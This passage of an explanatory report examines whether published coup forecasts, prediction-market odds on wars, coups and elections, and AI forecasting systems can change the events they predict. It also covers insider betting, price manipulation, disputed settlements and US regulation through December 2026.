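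Other forecasts come from groups of people. In August 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative began asking volunteers, in *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024), for the chance of a coup somewhere on the continent within six months. The group's answer fell from 53% in the first month to 28% in the final period, which ended with a coup in Madagascar in October 2025. One forecaster on the site had calculated that Africa averaged 1.65 successful coups a year from 1960 to 2023, which implies an 81% chance of at least one in a year. The forecaster mistakenly halved this to get 40% for six months, when the same average implies 56%, close to the group's first answer. A forecast for a whole continent is unlikely to help soldiers coordinate a mutiny, because it gives no army a reason to think its own officers are about to act.

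### Why the top-ranked country usually has no coup

Coups are so rare that a country can have a far higher risk than average and still be very likely to get through the year without one. Some forecasts cover a broader event, irregular leadership change, in which a leader gains or loses power outside the country's rules, through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) uses about 27,000 monthly observations of countries, which contain 45 such changes, a rate of 0.17% per country each month, or about 1% over six months.

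The table shows the top-ranked country in three forecasts by Ward, Beger and their colleagues. The 2015 figure comes from their blog, Predictive Heuristics.

| Period | Event forecast | Top-ranked country | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2014 | Irregular leadership change | Ukraine | 28% | No |
| January–June 2015 | Irregular leadership change | Burkina Faso | 5.8% | No |
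| 2017 | Coup attempt | Burundi | 12% | No |

These misses do not show that the forecasts were wrong, because even if all three probabilities were right, there was about a 60% chance that none of the events would happen. Timing also matters, since Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power for about a week in September 2015, less than three months after the forecast period ended.

A list of high-risk countries is more useful than the top-ranked country alone. Ward and Beger point out that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one coup attempt on average, though in about 35% of years all ten would have none. They also thought their 2017 figures were probably too high, because the probabilities added up to about five attempts and recent years had seen only two to four. Scaling the total down to three would reduce Burundi's risk from 12% to about 7%.

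### Thailand in 2014 and Turkey in 2016

On 8 May 2014, Beger and colleagues delivered their forecasts for April to September to the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Thailand ranked fourth of 168 countries, and on 22 May its army took power. The team wrote that day, in Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), that they could not yet share the report. It cannot have encouraged the Thai generals unless someone passed it to them, so the case is evidence that the team foresaw the risk of a coup, not that their forecast contributed to it.

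The forecast showed modest foresight. It gave Thailand a six-month probability of about 9%, nine times the average of about 1%. In a reply to a reader, Beger described 9% as 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month probability with a monthly rate. A later public version of the report ranks Thailand fifth, at 6%. The forecast used data only up to March, but by the time the team delivered it, Thailand's Constitutional Court had already removed the prime minister.

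Ulfelder's public list for 2014 ranked Thailand tenth for coup risk. Thai officers could have read it, but they hardly needed it to know that a coup was possible. Their predecessors had launched more than a dozen coups and attempts, and protest leaders had been asking the army to step in since December. The team's post suggests that protesters and the government were already acting on the belief that a coup might come. Those expectations may well have shaped the crisis without any influence from published forecasts.

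The failed attempt by part of Turkey's army to seize power in July 2016 is the usual example of a coup that the models missed. According to Crisis Group's *How Do You Forecast a Coup?*, Turkey did not fit the statistical profile of a country at risk, and data gathered by Ulfelder gave it a 2.5% chance. Crisis Group, which sends analysts to countries in conflict, argues that people in a country can notice things the statistics leave out, such as tension between a president and the generals. This is plausible, but the article applies it to Turkey in hindsight and cites no warning of the attempt from Crisis Group's own analysts.

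Ward and Beger later checked what their models would have shown with data available before 2016. Turkey ranked 11th out of 161 countries for a failed coup and 26th for any attempt. A test run after the event is less convincing than a published forecast. Neither the 2.5% estimate nor these rankings show whether a prominent warning would have led the government to act sooner or the plotters to give up.

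### What happened when people read the forecasts

The clearest recorded reaction to a public coup forecast also comes from Thailand. Ward and Beger's 2017 list ranked the country second, with an 11% chance of an attempt. The generals who had taken power in 2014 still ruled, so the forecast was of a coup against a military government. Within two days, the defence minister and the army chief had both publicly ruled out a coup, The Nation reported in *Govt denies 'Washington Post' assertion Thailand faces high risk of coup* (2017). An opposition politician said Thailand should have ranked first.

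A defence ministry spokesman told Khaosod English (2017) that there was an "89-percent chance of a coup not taking place" and that people could worry if the chance of a coup reached 60% or 70%. Yearly models almost never produce figures that high. If officials ignore anything lower, these forecasts will hardly ever prompt them to act. However, the spokesman was playing down a warning and may not have described what the ministry does in private.

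The army chief's denial could have discouraged a coup by making clear to other officers that he would not lead one, but he had said much the same when he took the post the previous October. No coup followed in 2017, which was the likely result anyway. The authorities tightened security around the prime minister and defence minister that week, but The Nation attributes this to an online assassination threat.

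CoupCast had more chances to influence people because it published monthly estimates for every national leader. Curtis Bell created it at One Earth Future, an American non-profit that ran it from 2016 to 2021. *Predicting Regime Change*, a summary of a Washington Post report, describes how the team combined a random forest with a set of regression models. They had only about 600 past coups and attempts to learn from. In 2021, CoupCast correctly predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali.

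In an interview with the Post, One Earth Future's executive director doubted that the predictions could meaningfully affect policy. This was one reason the organisation gave the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. According to CoupCast's website, Powell later took charge of it and planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. The director was well placed to know whether officials used the forecasts, but much less so to know whether military officers or investors did. Still, if a monthly public forecast could run for five years without its sponsor seeing an effect on policy, it looks optimistic to hope that warnings will prompt outside governments to prevent coups.

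No published study appears to have tested whether a public coup forecast makes a coup more or less likely. There also seems to be no documented case of a donor, an investor or a plotter acting because of a published risk score.

### How rulers respond to the danger of a coup

Research on how rulers behave when a coup seems likely gives some idea of what a credible forecast might do. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated each country's yearly risk of a coup and of a revolution from the leader's health and time in office, the economy and the political system. They then tested whether these estimates predicted changes in the "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power.

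The estimated risks predicted such changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. The coalition tended to shrink where the main danger was a coup, which fits a leader purging disloyal insiders. It tended to grow where the main danger was a revolution, as the leader made concessions. Where both dangers were high, institutions changed a great deal but in no consistent direction. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that coups should be hard to predict because a leader who sees signs of one can try to prevent it.

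Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not measure what leaders believed in this study. They used their own risk estimates instead, so the conditions behind those estimates might have changed institutions other than through leaders' beliefs. Jun Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* reaches a different conclusion about purges, finding that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily unable to mount a coup. Sudduth also argues that as the risk of a coup rises, leaders become less likely to start weakening the army's ability to organise one, because attacking people who can strike back is dangerous.

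The two accounts may describe different stages. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure changes over three years, long enough for a frightened leader to buy the army's loyalty and then purge it once the danger has passed. If Sudduth is right, an alarming forecast might lead first to pay rises, and the arrests would come later, when the forecast had fallen. A researcher who looked for purges only straight after a warning would miss them.

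Purges are also so common that one following a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, about 25 a year. At that rate, many would follow a high forecast by chance. The dataset ends seven years before Ulfelder's first yearly forecast, so it cannot show whether published forecasts changed how often rulers purged their armies.

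### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose forecasters give 20 countries a 20% chance of a coup and another 140 countries a 1% chance, and that these figures are right if nobody reacts. If the forecasters issue warnings for the 20 high-risk countries, those countries will have four coups on average and the rest 1.4, so about three-quarters of coups will happen in countries that were warned. But if the warnings lead those 20 governments to take precautions that cut their risk by three-quarters, their countries will average one coup, while the others will still average 1.4. The warnings will have prevented three coups, but most of the remaining coups will happen in countries that received no warning, and 19 of the 20 warnings will look like false alarms.

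A rival who had put the risk in those 20 countries at 5%, and whom everyone had ignored, would now seem the better forecaster. The rival's average squared error is 0.048, compared with 0.070 for the original forecasters. If the governments had done nothing, the original forecasters would have had the lower error, 0.160 compared with 0.183. Anyone who chose between them on past scores would hire the rival, who had underestimated the danger. A model retrained on those years would underestimate it in the same way.

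If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right, rulers have always prevented many coups that they saw coming, even before anyone published forecasts. Powell and Thyne's list omits plots that never became overt, so a model fitted to such a list estimates the risk that remains after rulers' usual precautions. That estimate is the right one to publish as long as publication does not lead rulers to take extra precautions.

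Recording failed plots would help. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 281 conspiracies since 1945, alongside 472 successful coups and 408 attempts. But a ruler can invent a conspiracy to justify a purge, and a government that prevents a coup by paying its soldiers on time leaves no conspiracy to record. Forecasters could also log each warning and what the government did next, and compare similar countries that did and did not respond.

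### Models that become less accurate

Models also fail when the world changes, so a run of false alarms is not evidence that warnings prevent crises. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues re-tested an influential model of political instability that Jack Goldstone and others published in 2010. The model was most accurate for 1995–2004, the period its creators had used to check it, and less accurate afterwards. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and non-violent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

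The type of error helps distinguish this decay from an effect of publication. If warnings prevent crises, countries with high forecasts should have fewer crises than predicted. If the causes of instability have changed, crises should also occur in countries that the model rated as safe. Goldstone's model gave most weight to partial democracies with factional politics, whereas the Arab uprisings of 2011 occurred in autocracies. Publication is unlikely to explain such misses, unless low scores made rulers careless. Bowlsby and colleagues found that these uprisings account for only part of the decline in accuracy, so the remaining errors would need the same check.

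Ulfelder's yearly forecasts cannot have started the decline in coup attempts, which began in the late 1990s, more than a decade before the forecasts did. Ward and Beger suggest that mobile phones and the internet may have made it harder for plotters to convince a country that they had already won. Coups have since become more common again in Africa, where the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists nine between 2020 and 2023. A model fitted mainly to the calmer years before 2020 would have underestimated the risk even if nobody had read its forecasts.

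### Publishing or withholding a warning

Forecasters have supplied both governments and the public. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) describe regular forecasts for a government task force, which they updated monthly during 2015. One Earth Future publicly released the data behind CoupCast on the first Tuesday of each month.

A private warning gives officers no shared signal, but it also doesn't reach citizens who might help prevent a coup. An article in Waging Nonviolence describes a hypothetical case in which forecasters put the risk of a successful coup at 30%, or 20% if activists train people to resist one. The activists can use this forecast to decide whether a ten-point reduction is worth the effort. If the private warning goes to the threatened government, that government may use it as an excuse to arrest its opponents.

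The case for publishing is strongest for yearly forecasts based on facts that change slowly. They give plotters little new information and no date on which to act, and they rarely put the chance of a coup above 15%. Publishing a forecast that jumped to 60% during a crisis would be riskier, because officers could read the jump as a sign that others were about to act. Delaying such updates would reduce that risk but also delay the warning to everyone else.

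To study the effect of publication, forecasters could make honest estimates of coup risk for every country each year, publish a random half and keep the rest sealed. At three or four coup attempts a year, a reliable result would take roughly 25 to 30 years, even if publication halved the risk. Purges, military pay rises and movements of money abroad are more frequent, so researchers could find out much sooner whether publication affects them.

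## Prediction markets on wars, coups and elections

A research group can delay an alarming coup forecast or keep it private, whereas a prediction market publishes a new forecast with every trade. Market forecasts also often concern a particular week or day.

### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 40 cents, news sites report a 40% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this way of reading prices as common where there is plenty of trading. A trader who thinks the real chance is 50% expects to gain an average of ten cents per contract by buying at 40 cents, and such purchases push the price up.

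The price can differ from traders' average belief about the chance of an event. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), the economist Charles Manski imagined traders who all stake the same sum on whichever side they think is underpriced. A price of 40 cents then means only that 40% of them put the chance above 40%. The average belief could be as low as about 16%, if those traders are barely above 40% and the rest think the event impossible, or as high as about 64%, if those traders are certain of the event and the rest are just below 40%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that with a more realistic spread of opinion, the price is usually close to the average.

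Prices can be especially misleading when a contract covers a rare event, such as a coup, and has a distant deadline. Suppose a contract on a coup within a year costs 4 cents when the true chance is 1%. Betting against the coup costs 96 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, traders have little reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest too. Readers will then see a risk four times the true one.

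### How large the markets have become

Exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator, handled more than $25 billion of trading in 2025, according to the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). One of them, Kalshi, handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026). About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which pay only if several predictions all come true. The venture firm a16z put the industry's October volume at $123.6 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That figure is notional, which usually means that a contract bought for five cents counts as a full dollar.

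Most of this money is not bet on politics. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi and drove most of the growth that Radde (2026) describes in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading at $2.7 billion on the 2026 elections and $8.5 billion on those in 2024. Traders had already staked roughly $3 billion on the 2028 elections.

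Prediction market prices can reach far more people than the traders who bet on them. In December 2025, CNN agreed to use Kalshi's odds, and a month later Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, made a similar agreement with Polymarket.

### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

In 2003, a research agency of the US defence department planned a Policy Analysis Market, where people would bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Its website gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king as examples of possible bets. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on terrorism, and the department cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded. Critics feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks or place bets to mislead American intelligence. The economist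 Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, answered that the stakes would have been too small to make an attack worthwhile.

Those critics had several different dangers in mind, which people still confuse. An insider may trade on a secret. A trader may move a price to create a false impression. A bettor may try to change the event, or what journalists and officials say about it. The odds may also change the behaviour of people who never bet. Only this last effect is reflexivity in the full sense, in which a published forecast alters the event it describes, but manipulated prices and false reports can contribute to it by misleading those people.

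### Insiders and military secrets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on insiders. It covers 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. About 5% of the markets were political, but they attracted $19.7 billion of the $54.4 billion wagered. The study defines a long shot as a bet of at least $2,500 by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of such bets should win.

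| Type of market | Long shots that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What a politician will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

The military figure is too high to dismiss as luck, but it does not mean that insiders placed half the bets. Bets on the same event win together, so a few surprise attacks could account for many of the wins. Ordinary traders may also have underestimated the risk of war, as they did Donald Trump's chances in 2024. The pattern is much weaker for other decisions made in private. Across all markets whose outcome depended on an army, government, central bank or similar body, 27.6% of long shots won, only about four percentage points more than in markets that depended on the public.

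The timing of the bets is another clue. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods. However, the study counts back from when Polymarket settled each market, so some winners may have bet after seeing the news but before the price adjusted.

The study avoids this problem in its closer look at the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025 by leaving out bets placed after the attack. Eight accounts had placed 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292 in total, on an attack by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday, mostly in the final hours beforehand. They made $1.8 million. Four of the eight bought almost nothing but winning contracts and held nearly all of them to the end, although most traders sell some of their contracts when the price rises. The American military had used decoy bombers to hide the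 timing of the attack, which makes it less plausible that these traders were making well-informed guesses.

In February 2026, Israel charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations. In the United States, bets placed before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 drew suspicion. One account turned roughly $30,000 into more than $400,000 by betting that he would be out of power by the end of January. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that in April, prosecutors charged a member of the US military with insider trading over bets on the operation. Of these examples, the Maduro contract is the closest to a bet on a coup, because it paid out if a ruler lost power by a certain date. Palace guards plotting a coup would know as much about its timing as the soldiers on the Maduro raid knew about theirs.

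The evidence is less clear for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found six new accounts that had made about $1 million by betting that the United States would strike by that day. But as Walberg (2026) notes in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market*, much of the world already expected the attack. Warships had moved into position and officials were hinting at it, so a well-timed bet is weaker evidence of secret information than it was in June 2025.

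Contracts on narrow dates make secrets more valuable. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, contracts on a specific day cost an average of 10 cents, compared with 43 cents for contracts covering more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of about $9,000 on a specific day and about $1,300 on the longer period.

An insider's bet on an attack moves a price that the target can see, though the bet does not by itself make the attack more or less likely. Other traders watch for such bets and copy them, some with AI programs built for the purpose, so one bet can move the odds further than the insider's money alone would.

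### Moving a price on purpose

Walberg imagines an anonymous trader who spends millions of dollars on contracts predicting an Israeli strike on Iran and lifts the odds from 25% to 60% within hours. Iran's government cannot tell whether the trader has inside knowledge or is faking a leak. Walberg argues that a government could bluff this way for a few million dollars, whereas sending an aircraft carrier costs hundreds of millions.

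Other traders can profit by betting against the manipulator. Suppose the manipulator spends $3 million at an average price of 42.5 cents. That buys about 7 million contracts, which are worth only about $1.8 million if the chance of a strike is really 25%. Traders who recognise the bluff and take the other side can expect to gain the $1.2 million difference. But few people can be sure enough about a secret military decision to make that bet.

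Early research found that manipulation rarely had a lasting effect on prices. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the races, with no clear effect on the final odds. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied their own trades during the 2000 presidential campaign, suspicious trades in 2004 and records of much older election betting on Wall Street. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their previous level. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in which some traders earned more if the price ended up high. The other traders allowed for this, and the prices were no less accurate.

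*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025) reports a larger and less reassuring experiment, in which Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The effect on prices faded over time but was still visible 60 days later. It was weaker in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities, such as a published forecast. Play money gives traders less reason to correct a mistake, so the effect might have faded faster on Polymarket, where people trade with real money. But a contract on a coup in a small country would have few of these protections, because hardly anyone would trade it and there would be no poll to check it against.

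A distorted market price can affect a crisis even if it returns to normal within three hours. Such a brief distortion does little harm to a forecast of an election three months away, but during a mutiny, garrison commanders may be choosing sides in those three hours, and the price could influence their choice.

Outsiders struggle to tell a manipulator from someone with a strong opinion. In 2012, one trader lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney on the Intrade market. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who studied the trades, could not establish whether the trader was trying to make Romney look competitive. In 2024, a French trader spent so much on Trump contracts that many people suspected manipulation, but the trader had commissioned private polls and made about $85 million when Trump won.

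### Pressure on reporters and disputed results

Someone has to decide the outcome of a contract, and bettors can pressure whoever supplies the facts. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and missiles that air defences intercepted did not count. People who stood to lose money pressed Fabian to write that only fragments of an interceptor had fallen. Some threatened to kill him. Fabian did not change the story and went to the police.

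If the threats had worked, Israelis would have read that their defences had stopped a missile that in fact got through. A false report could matter more during a coup, when officers are trying to find out who controls the radio station and which units have changed sides. Local reporters would be easier to find than Fabian's anonymous critics, and they might have no police to turn to.

Polymarket used maps of Ukraine from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle bets. In November 2025, the institute disclosed an unauthorised change to its map near the town of Myrnohrad. The change appeared around the time a contract on the town's capture was due to be settled. The timing suggests a connection with betting but does not prove one.

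Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024 raised a different problem, which was how to settle bets on a disputed result. The electoral council declared that Maduro had won but did not publish detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. Polymarket's rules named official information as the main source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. Holders of a digital token called UMA voted on the dispute and decided for González. Traders who had relied on the official announcement lost their money.

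Maduro stayed in office anyway, so the settlement evidently did not decide who governed. But it shows how hard the odds are to interpret in a disputed election. A price of 70 cents might mean a 70% chance that a candidate gets more votes, that the authorities declare the candidate the winner, or that token holders settle the contract that way. Protesters who compare the odds with an official result may therefore be comparing two different things.

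### Reactions from people who never bet

Betting odds have changed an outcome in at least one clear, though trivial, case. In October 2025, traders were betting on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, would use when it presented its quarterly results. At the end of the presentation, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out the words that had not yet been used. He had full control over the outcome and nothing to lose by changing it, whereas a president deciding on war has far more to lose. The clearest sign of a wider effect is the jump in PredictIt's odds and bond yields on election night in 2018, but that involved prices, not political decisions.

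Walberg argues that a sudden rise in the odds of a strike could lead the other side to disperse its forces, speed up its defences or reconsider escalation. His example is hypothetical, and he cites no case of a government doing so because of the odds. The argument also depends on how much a change in the odds would alter a government's choice.

A jump in the odds of an attack changes a government's decision only if it crosses the threshold at which the government would act, and that threshold is much lower for minor precautions than for desperate measures. Suppose dispersing aircraft does 1 unit of harm to a government's interests, and an attack on exposed aircraft does 10. Dispersal is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds 10%, so a cautious government will have dispersed its aircraft before the odds rise from 25% to 60%. Suppose also that suffering the first blow would do 100 units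 of harm, and striking first would do 80 because it makes war certain. Striking first then makes sense only if the chance of attack exceeds 80%, so Walberg's jump would change neither decision.

The June 2025 attack allows a rough check of whether market prices warned Iran. Iran had been at war with Israel for eight days and already had good reason to take precautions. Satellite images showed trucks at the Fordow nuclear site on 19 and 20 June, but the sharp price rises that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found came only in the hours before the attack on the 21st, so they cannot explain the trucks. Iran's air defences did not fire on the American bombers, so if anyone in Tehran noticed the prices, it made no visible difference. In February 2026, many people, including traders in these markets, expected war, but Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, still died in the first day's strikes.

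Two attacks on one country are a small sample, and Iran had its own intelligence services. A rebel group or a poor government with few other sources of information might take the odds more seriously. It could then make the forecast wrong by dispersing its forces, or make it come true by striking first.

Prediction markets on coups are dangerous because they combine a date with a public price. Unlike a yearly coup forecast, a contract on whether a president will fall by Friday gives officers a day to act. If its price jumped from 5% to 40%, officers across the country could see that somebody was willing to risk money on a coup that week. The president could see it too, so plotters who wanted surprise would have good reason to stay out of the market. A plotter with little support might still buy contracts, hoping to make a coup look inevitable.

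### Accuracy and early warning

Defenders of these markets argue that people forecast more carefully when they can lose money. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC says that prices may quickly reflect new information and cites economists' research on Kalshi's markets on the economy. Inflation and interest rates suit this kind of forecasting because official figures arrive on a schedule and traders can learn from their mistakes, but traders get much less practice at predicting secret attacks and coups.

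Polymarket has defended its war markets by saying that people affected by the attacks found answers in them that television news could not provide. A family in Tehran that saw the odds of a strike jump might have had time to leave the city. The odds did rise before the bombs fell in June 2025, and officials were not going to issue a warning.

But the same evidence shows that the warning came only hours ahead. Large long-shot bets on military questions won 52% of the time, so the prices at which traders placed them must have been too low. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective does not count how often prices jumped without an attack following, so readers cannot tell how reliable a jump is as a warning. The warning also comes partly from people breaking the law. Keeping soldiers and officials out would make the markets fairer to other traders, but the markets would then probably give less notice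 of an attack. If regulators failed to keep them out, the warning would reach air-defence commanders as well as families deciding whether to flee.

This dilemma is much smaller for elections. Millions of voters decide the result, few secrets could reveal it, and traders can check the price against polls. Election odds do not expose soldiers to an enemy, though they may still mislead people about how close a race is.

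### The rules in December 2026

In 2010, the US Congress allowed the CFTC to block contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC went further in 2011 with a rule whose text prohibits all such contracts on registered exchanges.

Elections are not on that list, and the CFTC tried to stop election betting by treating it as gaming. It barred Kalshi from offering contracts on control of Congress. A federal court overturned that decision in 2024, holding that a contract involves gaming only if the event itself is a game, which an election is not. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 and withdrew a proposal to define election contracts as gaming in February 2026. Registered exchanges can therefore offer election contracts.

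On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule that replaces the blanket prohibition in its 2011 rule with a review of individual contracts. The agency expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination are contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The new rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, and the 2011 rule applies until then.

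A review must begin within ten days of a contract's listing and can take 90 days. If the CFTC issues no order by then, the contract may stay listed. That timetable is too slow for a crisis, because a contract on whether a government will fall this month would usually settle before the deadline. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) criticised the June proposal for treating a failure to review a contract as approval, which a later commission might find hard to reverse.

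The listed activities do not include coups by name. A contract on a violent coup might count as one on war or unlawful activity, but many contracts depend only on whether a leader leaves office by a certain date, whatever the reason. Kalshi offered one on Khamenei and, after he died, settled it at the last price before his death, under a clause meant to stop people from profiting from a death. The new rule applies when settlement depends on a listed activity, so it may not cover a contract that pays the same for a resignation, an election defeat or a coup.

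From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should make it easier to find insiders on registered exchanges. But much of the trading on wars has taken place on Polymarket's international platform, where accounts have had no verified names. Gouker cites a report that the CFTC has reopened an investigation into whether Americans can still use the platform.

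Members of Congress have proposed stricter laws. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would stop federal officials and their staff from trading on government decisions when they have inside information, but would leave the public odds in place. The BETS OFF Act would ban betting on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions, and on events whose outcome one person knows or controls. This would remove the odds on those events from legal American exchanges. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective has urged the CFTC to prohibit contracts on military events, and the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) wants it to treat betting on elections and geopolitical events as contrary to the public interest.

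Several European countries have acted under their gambling laws instead. Polymarket stopped accepting bets from France after the French regulator examined it in 2024. Romania blacklisted the site in October 2025, and Portugal ordered it to stop operating in January 2026 after heavy betting on the presidential election. These measures stop some people from betting, but like bans on exit polls, they do little to prevent voters or officers from seeing the odds.

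## AI systems as producers and carriers of political forecasts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a probability of a coup in any country as soon as someone asks, while a prediction market gives odds only after someone lists a contract and others trade it. In 2026 the best forecasting systems built on these models roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions about the future, but it is much less certain how well they forecast coups.

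### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems predict future events. Answering 50% every time scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, while the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Someone who put 68.9% on every event that happened and 31.1% on every event that didn't would also score 68.9.

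The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledged that its statistical adjustment for these differences grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, made the same objection in *Not So Fast*. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison.

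Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI bots with professional forecasters by giving both the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the team of top bots scored against the team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
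|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The near-tie is between the bot team and the professional team, and being grouped into a team improved the bots' results more, on average, than the professionals'.

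### How an AI system makes a forecast

A system from the company Cassi AI led ForecastBench in July. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Simpler bots follow the same outline. Metaculus gives its own bots a question, the rules for deciding the answer, and a summary of the news. It instructs them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. It also tells them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

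Developers often run a model several times, or run several models, and take the average or median forecast. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### Elections and coups

The headline scores for ForecastBench and the Metaculus test do not separate elections from coups. According to Epoch AI, a research group, ForecastBench draws some questions from prediction markets and others from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence. The Metaculus test mixes political questions with questions on other subjects, such as Tesla's car deliveries.

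An AI system forecasting a major election can consult polls and market odds, and the odds are hard to improve on. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of the AI and human forecasters with enough results to test, 442 had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A good AI election forecast is therefore likely to be about as accurate as the market it consults.

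There may be no prediction market or polls for a coup in a small country, and an average score is a poor measure of skill at predicting one. Suppose 100 countries have one coup a year between them. A forecaster who always answers 0% has an average squared error of 0.010. Another forecaster correctly gives ten countries a 10% risk each and the rest 0%. The second set of forecasts is far more useful, but its average squared error is only slightly lower, at 0.009.

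Armed conflict is also hard to forecast because it is rare. One model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) gave places with conflict a higher risk than places without it in about 93% of comparisons. Yet averaged over possible warning thresholds, only about 27% of its warnings were right, compared with about 5% for Ward and Beger's coup models. None of these are language models, but the same rarity makes forecasting difficult for language models too.

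Techniques that work well on ordinary questions could also distort coup forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) raise every forecast below 5% to 5% because their scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. An irregular change of leader happens in about 0.17% of country-months, so the same 5% minimum would put the monthly risk in a typical country about 30 times too high.

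During a crisis, AI models might instead err by revising their forecasts too little. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites the EvolveCast study, which found that models usually do this when given new evidence. Instructions that favour the status quo could make the problem worse. Such a system would be slow to warn of a coup, but also less likely to produce the sudden jump in its forecast that officers might read as a signal.

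### Where the forecasts reach people

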